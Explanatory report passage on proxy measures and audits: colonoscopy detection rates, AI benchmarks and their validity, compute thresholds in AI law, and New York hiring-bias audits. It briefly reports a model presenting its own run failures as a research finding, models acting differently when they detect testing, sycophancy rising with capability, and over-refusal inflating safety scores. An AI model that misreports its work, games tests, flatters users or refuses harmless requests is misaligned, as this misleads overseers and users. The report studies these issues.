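The polyp detection rate is the easiest colonoscopy measure to inflate, because it counts growths of any kind. Many people have tiny, harmless polyps near the rectum. A doctor who finds polyps in 40% of patients could remove one of these from a tenth of the remaining patients and reach 46% without preventing any cancer. This would not raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR), because a pathologist has to confirm each adenoma.

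Doctors with high ADRs remove more harmless tissue. In a study of 1,925 screening colonoscopies by 14 specialists, summarised in NEJM, ADR had a correlation of about 0.7 with the share of patients from whom the doctor removed tissue that was neither an adenoma nor a serrated polyp. With 14 doctors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. The correlation is poor evidence of gaming, because removing normal tissue does not raise ADR. A doctor who looks harder, or removes anything doubtful, will remove more tissue of every kind, and the unnecessary removals are still a burden on patients.

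*Factors Associated with Polyp Detection Rate in European Colonoscopy Practice* (Spada, Koulaouzidis and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the feared manipulation of polyp counts may not happen. In the paper's own survey of 12 countries, doctors found polyps in 40.5% of examinations, close to the European minimum of 40%. This figure is an average over many doctors, so it cannot show whether unusually many of them have rates just above that minimum. Participants also chose which examinations to report. Stronger evidence against manipulation comes from the Polish comparison of quality measures, in which the polyp detection rate predicted later cancers about as well as ADR did. Widespread padding of polyp counts would have weakened that link, although doctors at the time may have had little reason to pad them.

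Some measures of serrated polyps count only those in the proximal colon, and Rex warns that doctors might record that region's boundary in a more favourable place. Measures that depend on a polyp's size have a similar weakness because doctors usually estimate size by eye.

### Telling improvement from gaming and chance

Scores often rise after an audit even if nobody has improved or cheated. In the earlier shrinkage example, a doctor who scored 20% on 50 examinations had an expected true ADR of 24%, so the next year's score should rise by about four points by chance alone. An auditor who retrains every doctor with a very low score will see most of their scores rise, even if the training is useless. A comparison group shows how much scores rise without the training. In the Dutch trial of online training, the scores of doctors who did not get the course rose too.

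A comparison group cannot rule out gaming, because only the audited group has a reason to game. Official figures showed that by March 2003 almost no patients in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. This difference makes a UK-wide trend an unlikely explanation for England's improvement. But the English hospitals supplied the figures that determined their own ratings, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine.

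Outcomes that auditees do not record themselves, such as mortality for emergency departments and cancer registry data for colonoscopy, are much better evidence of real improvement. In the Polish study of yearly feedback, patients of doctors whose adenoma detection rate (ADR) was classed as improved had fewer interval cancers. Relabelling examinations or stopping at the first adenoma would not have produced that difference. The study could not isolate the effect of a higher ADR, but its result makes it unlikely that most of the rise was gaming. However, those doctors received only feedback, and the result may not hold where doctors can lose their jobs over a low ADR.

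## Do AI test scores pass the same checks?

Developers and outside testers judge AI models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A benchmark score is a proxy, and as with the ADR, an auditor needs to know whether models with higher scores also do better on the outcome the score stands in for, and what happens to that outcome when a developer pushes the score up. There is much less evidence on either point for benchmarks than for colonoscopy.

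### Index scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks its own staff do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A model's score is the share of the marking criteria it meets, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

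In October 2026, the index and the work scores agreed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and each met 65% of the criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six models, including the successors to those two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The successors scored highest on the index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

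A top score on the index therefore did not mean that a model's work was good enough to hand over. Six models are too few to tell whether models with higher index scores do better work. Even a correlation of 0.8 between index and work scores would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Noisy grading and the narrow range of scores among leading models would also make the correlation look weaker than it is.

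Models with similar totals on the index can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits the October index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software, 164 to 167. An auditor worried about cyberattacks would presumably care more about the software scores than the total.

Hand grading is also a proxy for the outcome. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work a model can take over.

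The result depends heavily on whether the grader gives partial credit. Epoch would have rejected or revised all the tasks behind that 65%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a stricter measure, the Remote Labor Index, which counts only the freelance projects where human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. A model that met 65% of the criteria on every project but never matched the professional would score zero.

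A small lead on a test of professional work may not reflect a real difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multistep assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model had taken over. Those nine tasks probably don't explain the gap, since Astra would need to have scored about 69 points higher on them than on the whole set. Chance might explain it, because if two equally good models each passed about half of 122 pass-or-fail tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about six points. Partial credit and the use of the same tasks for both models would reduce that figure.

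An index can change even when the models don't. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, revised its own index twice in one week in 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, gives the scores:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

The tester had removed a test that was too easy for the best models, added new ones, and raised the share of unpublished questions from 20% to 45% to stop models from scoring well from memory. These changes were sensible, but with an audit threshold of 60 on this index, both models would have been above it at the start of the week and below it at the end.

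### What evidence do benchmarks come with?

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

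The 53.4% figure is generous, because reviewers could count an author's argument that the tasks were realistic as evidence. A benchmark supported only by such an argument is roughly where the ADR was in 2002, when specialists had good reasons to think it mattered but nobody had yet linked it to interval cancer. The percentages are also approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers older benchmarks, so it may not describe those developers rely on now.

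EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, asked models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Average accuracy was 27 percentage points lower without the options. If every model lost the same 27 points, their ranking and the scores' correlation with any outcome would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark of 70% would be harder to reach without the options.

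Without outcome data, researchers can at least check whether tests agree with one another as they should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the two usual conditions. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied the first condition to 56 benchmarks. Tests with the same capability label, such as reasoning, ranked models in much the same order, but tests with the same safety label often did not. This may be because "safety" covers several different things, so the researchers do not take the result as proof that the safety tests are badly made.

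That explanation fits the results of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three underlying abilities, one of which was strictness in refusing requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. So a model can score well on the first two by refusing many requests, including ones it should answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem applies here too, because an audit that scores only one of two competing tasks gives the developer a reason to neglect the other.

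TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, belonged to a second group that was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). A developer could honestly call any of the eight a safety benchmark, and its model's rank would depend a good deal on which one it chose.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark might also measure mostly how capable a model is. In that case a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, name in their title. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale. Then they calculated the one weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component:

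$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is benchmark $j$'s weight. The capability score captured 71% of the variation in these benchmark scores. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

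| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

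The first three are close to capability tests. If one number captures 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with that number at about 0.84 ($\sqrt{0.71}$), only slightly more strongly than ETHICS does. At the other end of the table, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may really make fewer false statements, and people may be better off for it. But the score then adds little to what a capability test already shows, which was also the doubt about adding serrated lesion detection to the ADR. A low correlation doesn't prove that a score is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. With 26 models, the 95% interval around 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be low or fairly high.

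Later work suggests that the pattern depends on which models and tests researchers choose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The correlation between capability and scores on a misalignment test was −0.45 among the first 21 models, +0.54 among six added models, +0.01 among another 13, and −0.16 across all 40. With groups this small, chance could account for much of the variation, so the first figure was not reliable on its own.

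A model's developer mattered more. Among models of similar capability, it accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in safety ranks on one measure and more than half on another. That is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that developers can affect safety scores separately from capability. On one older test, though, half of the 22 models refused every harmful request, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

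Validity checks can fail too. *Auditing the Audit* describes a self-check of five safety benchmarks on two models. The faults it lists include test changes that silently had no effect and software that misread the models' answers. After reviewing the scoring and statistics, the researchers treated none of the ten results as confirmed.

### Do better scores lead to better outcomes?

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on several written biology tests, and many people feared that AI would help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main set of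 tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With only nine completions, the ratio between the two groups could be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had in effect predicted a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. But it does contradict the predicted success rate, since about 21 of the people with AI would have finished if the true rate were 27%.

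In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further through the work even when they didn't finish. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and the written tests were a poor guide to how many novices would succeed. However, the study used the models of summer 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

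*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of novices who did benchmark tasks on a screen. Including human users improves on scoring the model alone, but this kind of study can't measure the practical difficulties that stop people in a laboratory.

An experiment can also compare an older model with a newer one, which comes closer to showing how much a higher score matters in practice. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model clearly helped, but this was a pilot study of one task, and a program's speed is as easy to score as any benchmark question. Calculating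 a trial-level figure like that of Buyse and colleagues would require similar experiments on many pairs of models, to see whether larger gains in score bring larger gains in people's work.

### What happens when developers aim at the score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models much as chess players are rated, using votes from users who compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On a chess scale, a model wins about 64% of votes against a model rated 100 points lower.

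Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by chance. The best of ten such scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a doctor with a true ADR of 30% did ten separate batches of 100 examinations and reported only the best batch, the reported ADR would average about 37%, above the American minimum of 35%. Singh and colleagues confirmed on the live leaderboard that submitting several versions raises the best score, even when the models are identical.

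When the versions do differ, some of the gain is real, because the highest scorer is probably better than the average one and the company can release that version. An outsider could estimate how much of the gain is luck by shrinking the score towards the average, but would first need to know how many versions the company tried and how each scored.

Unlike choosing the best score, training towards a score changes the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, much as schools teach pupils to a test, and say this is one reason scores can overstate how well models do real work. Keeping more of the questions unpublished, as Artificial Analysis did, makes such training harder.

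Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Some parts of validation are easier with AI than with doctors. Every model can attempt the same tasks, so nobody has to adjust for differences between patients. Testers can repeat each task until chance variation in the model's answers hardly matters, although the choice of tasks still matters. They can assign people to models at random, as METR did. The methods for handling noise, clustering and weak links between proxies apply equally to both fields.

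The first obstacle to applying the same checks to AI models is sample size. Corley and colleagues had 136 doctors, and later studies had several hundred. AI researchers have a few dozen leading models from a handful of companies, and models from one company tend to share data and methods and are often built from the same earlier model. Suppose 40 models come from eight developers, five from each, and each group of five carries as much information as two unrelated models. The effective sample size is then 16. An observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.69, compared with 0.14 to 0.45 for 136 doctors. Testing more models from the same eight companies would not narrow the interval for AI models much.

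Checking AI test scores against outcomes is harder. The Californian study of colonoscopy had 712 cancers and the laboratory trial had nine completions, but none of the catastrophes that most worry AI auditors has happened. When the outcome is zero for every model, the correlation can't be calculated, because its formula divides by the variation in the outcome. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If 40 independent models had caused no catastrophe, the data would still be compatible with a risk of about 7% per model.

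Researchers therefore measure more immediate outcomes instead, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. These are also proxies, so the argument again rests on a chain of them. Lawmakers have the same difficulty, and some have instead based their thresholds on the computing power used in training.

Developers also usually replace a model before anyone has measured its outcomes. Interval cancers often took years to appear, but most of the audited doctors were presumably still practising by then. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks after Epoch published its results for GPT-6 Astra.

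The relation between a score and an outcome might last longer. Schottinger and colleagues could use a doctor's ADR from one year to predict cancers among the next year's patients because the doctor was the same and had much the same habits. For AI, researchers would have to show that a given gain in score brought a similar gain in the outcome across several generations of models, even after developers began training for the test.

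How much these gaps matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If a high score on a test of dangerous capability leads to extra safeguards, a test that exaggerates real-world ability mostly causes unnecessary precautions. Suppose a justified safeguard does 100 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. By the earlier rule, flagging is worthwhile even if only a little over 1% of flags are correct, so a weak proxy may be good enough, as long as developers don't deliberately lower the score. If a high safety score instead lets a developer release a model without further checks, the same exaggeration exposes the public to the harm the audit was meant to prevent, so that use needs much stronger evidence than any of these benchmarks has so far.

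## Thresholds in AI law: training compute and hiring bias audits

A law that requires closer scrutiny of the riskiest AI models has to define which models it covers. Benchmark scores exist only after a model is built. Some lawmakers have instead chosen training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip used for training AI models, performs about $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations.

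### What the compute laws require

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act requires it to consider the model's size and training data, among other things, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

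Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, require them to reduce risks, or have a model taken off the market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July but left the compute threshold unchanged.

American law has used a threshold ten times higher. A presidential order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 reserves its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue test, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

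Revenue is a poor proxy for how dangerous a company's model is, though it is a reasonable one for whether the company can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler put the cost of $10^{26}$ operations at about $70 million in 2024, counting only the computing for the final training run. A start-up with ample investment but little revenue could pay that, exceed the compute threshold and still avoid the heavier duties.

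### From compute to risk

Training compute is used as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. According to an introductory recital in the EU AI Act, systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities". Heim and Koessler divide the argument into three steps, and the evidence weakens with each step.

The best-supported link is from compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which loss falls as training compute rises. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on useful tasks, but that relationship is less regular. On some tasks larger models did worse, at least for a time, and on others performance seemed to jump.

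How much risk a model's capabilities create also depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list factors such as how many people have both the desire and the means to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with emergencies. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A chain of three correlations is even less secure than the two-correlation chains from polyp detection to cancer. If all three are equally strong, each must exceed 0.87 to guarantee that compute and risk are positively correlated. If the parts of the measures that these correlations don't explain are unrelated, three correlations of 0.8 give an overall correlation of about 0.51. Nobody has estimated the actual correlations.

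The strength of the link probably also depends on the range of models compared. Across all AI models, compute varies by many factors of ten, and a model trained with $10^{21}$ operations is very unlikely to be as capable as one trained with $10^{26}$. Among leading models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, compute is probably a poor predictor of which is more dangerous. This restricted-range effect again makes compute better for excluding thousands of small models than for ranking the few large ones.

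### How developers can get more from less compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose they halve it every year. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $1.25\times10^{25}$ in three years and drop below the European threshold about four months later. If the computing power that a dollar buys also keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report for AI chips, the cost of training would fall from $70 million to about $3 million over the same three years.

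A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", a method called distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher but take fewer than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The law firm doubts that developers could avoid the European law this way, because regulators can also classify a model by its tested capabilities.

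Further training after the main run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, although it usually adds only about 1% to total compute. They would still count only the main run, partly because many companies adapt the same model and would otherwise each have to measure its compute again. The European rule includes the later stages too, but this hardly changes the count, so neither method captures the gain in capability. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold with a safety margin for such improvements, perhaps a factor of ten.

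Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below the threshold might match models above it this way. There are limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. If a threshold included this computation, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, so a regulator could not determine this before release.

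*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this steady erosion as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Only some of it is gaming. A company that distils a model to avoid an evaluation is gaming the threshold, but more efficient training methods also lower the regulator's compute count, and developing them is ordinary engineering.

### A first filter or an obsolete number?

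Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker found no policy that justified choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ over any other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, increase with model size but already appear in models far below either threshold.

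Hooker also shows that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The example is weaker than the difference in size suggests, because the models differed much less in training compute. Compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Llama's developers used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute, although it has over 22 times as many parameters. The result still supports Hooker's point about efficiency, but both models were below $10^{25}$ operations, so it doesn't show that a filter at that level would miss a dangerous model.

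Heim and Koessler accept that compute is crude but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer who wants to stay below a capability threshold may be able to lower a benchmark result while leaving the model almost as capable, but cutting compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model.

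They conclude that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final requirements. Exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and closer evaluation, and the evaluation results should decide which safeguards are necessary. This is the same two-stage design as sending an expert to watch a doctor with a low ADR. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for light duties such as registration, where a mistaken flag does little harm and governments learn who is building what.

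The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Hooker's evidence is a good reason not to restrict a model merely because training it took a lot of compute, and Heim and Koessler mostly agree. It is a weaker reason not to ask the model's developer for information. Hooker is more persuasive about the models that a threshold misses, because a later evaluation can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but models below it never get that evaluation.

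Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that moves each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and would combine several measures into a risk index. A moving threshold would keep up with growth, but the number of models it covered would depend on how many were released. If the law covered the top 1% of models and 1,000 came out in a year, it would cover 10. If other developers released 4,000 more tiny models, it would cover 50, although the large models were no more dangerous than before. Developers would also lose one of the main advantages of a fixed number, because they would have trouble knowing in advance whether a planned model would be covered. A risk index would bring back the problems of benchmark validity.

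### What has happened to the European threshold

In July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model above $10^{25}$ operations on the European market, though outside estimates put several others above that level. Hooker worried at the time that a threshold set too high would be "decorative", but Europe's has proved too low. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. Heim and Koessler found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown 32-fold over those two and a half years.

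It isn't obvious whether the training compute threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would the growing number of small companies that can afford to exceed it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, which is a legitimate aim but not evidence about risk.

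The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but in April the Commission had not committed to a change. This matters because Heim and Koessler defend a threshold that regulators keep up to date. Enforcement has meanwhile begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

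For the models it covers, the European law sets consequences that suit the strength of its proxy fairly well. Notification takes little effort, so by the earlier decision rule it can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong. Evaluation takes more work, but it provides better evidence for the next decision, and a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The fines of up to 3% of turnover are severe, but they are for failing to carry out a duty, not for using a lot of compute.

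An outdated compute threshold can flag more models than the regulator is able to examine. An office that can examine ten models closely in a year can cover every flagged model if there are five, but if there are fifty it has to choose among them, and compute is a poor guide for that choice. A capable model below the threshold is a more serious gap. The Commission can designate such a model, but the compute filter won't have flagged it, so the Commission first has to learn some other way that the model deserves attention.

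### Impact ratios in New York hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

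The audit's target is fair treatment regardless of race or sex, and its proxy is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

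That figure is also the threshold in the four-fifths rule, an older US government guideline. Under it, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact. The agency that enforces federal employment law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it. An employer that never commissions an audit has broken the city law, even if its tool is fair.

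The ratio can be low without unfair treatment, for instance if more applicants in one group have a licence that the job requires. A biased tool can also produce equal rates if it marks down a group whose applicants were stronger. The ratio doesn't account for differences among applicants, just as a doctor's unadjusted ADR doesn't account for differences among patients.

For tools that give each applicant a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, meaning the two shares are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men, women are selected at one-ninth of the men's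 rate, but the impact ratio is still 1.

### How often chance produces a low ratio

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and a fair tool gives everyone the same 20% chance of selection. By chance, it might select 23 people from one group and 18 from the other, for a ratio of 0.78. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about 42% of the time.

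| Applicants in each group | Chance that a fair tool's ratio falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 42% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

Now suppose the tool is biased, and members of one group have a 15% chance of selection instead of 20%. With 100 applicants in each group, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 62% of the time. A low ratio is only about one and a half times as likely from this biased tool as from the fair one, and the biased tool passes about 38% of the time. These rates depend on the selection rate as well as the number of applicants. If the fair tool selected half of all applicants, its ratio would fall below 0.8 only about 11% of the time.

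A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore have been a mistake for small samples unless it allowed for chance. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one ratio will be low by chance. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of the noisiest ratios but means no figures are published for those applicants.

### What the published audits contain

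Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), collected 13 audit reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 15 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 46% of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

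Missing data make most of these ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If a group has 100 known members, 20 of whom were selected, and another 50 applicants have unknown backgrounds, the group's selection rate could be anything from 13% to 47%. If the most selected group has a rate of 20%, the published ratio of 1 could really be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds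 as the known ones.

Some audits had little to do with the employer's hiring. The law lets several employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows invented test data when real data are too scarce, and 16% of the audit reports used invented data. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which measures nothing about the tool but may meet the law's literal requirements.

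Auditors even defined the ratio differently, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. No group's rate can exceed the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that was. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for these audits, also list impact ratios and data reliability among the difficulties.

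### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Most of the others may have broken no rule. Tracking software is not always a screening tool, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, according to DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders usually can't check. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or a breach.

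This discretion also distorts the published results. An employer that sees a poor ratio in a private test can drop the tool, which would be a good outcome, or decide that the law doesn't cover it. Either way, the ratio is never published, so the published ratios probably look better than those of all the tools in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

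The city has done little to check employers' judgments. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the review found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, whereas DCWP had found one. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the recommended changes. Their firm conducts bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

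Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and rise for later ones. If the city finds one breach in 17, the expected penalty for a first violation is about $29, far less than an audit is likely to cost. Publishing a low ratio may cost an employer much more, because applicants and federal agencies could use it as evidence of discrimination. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has good reason not to publish an audit.

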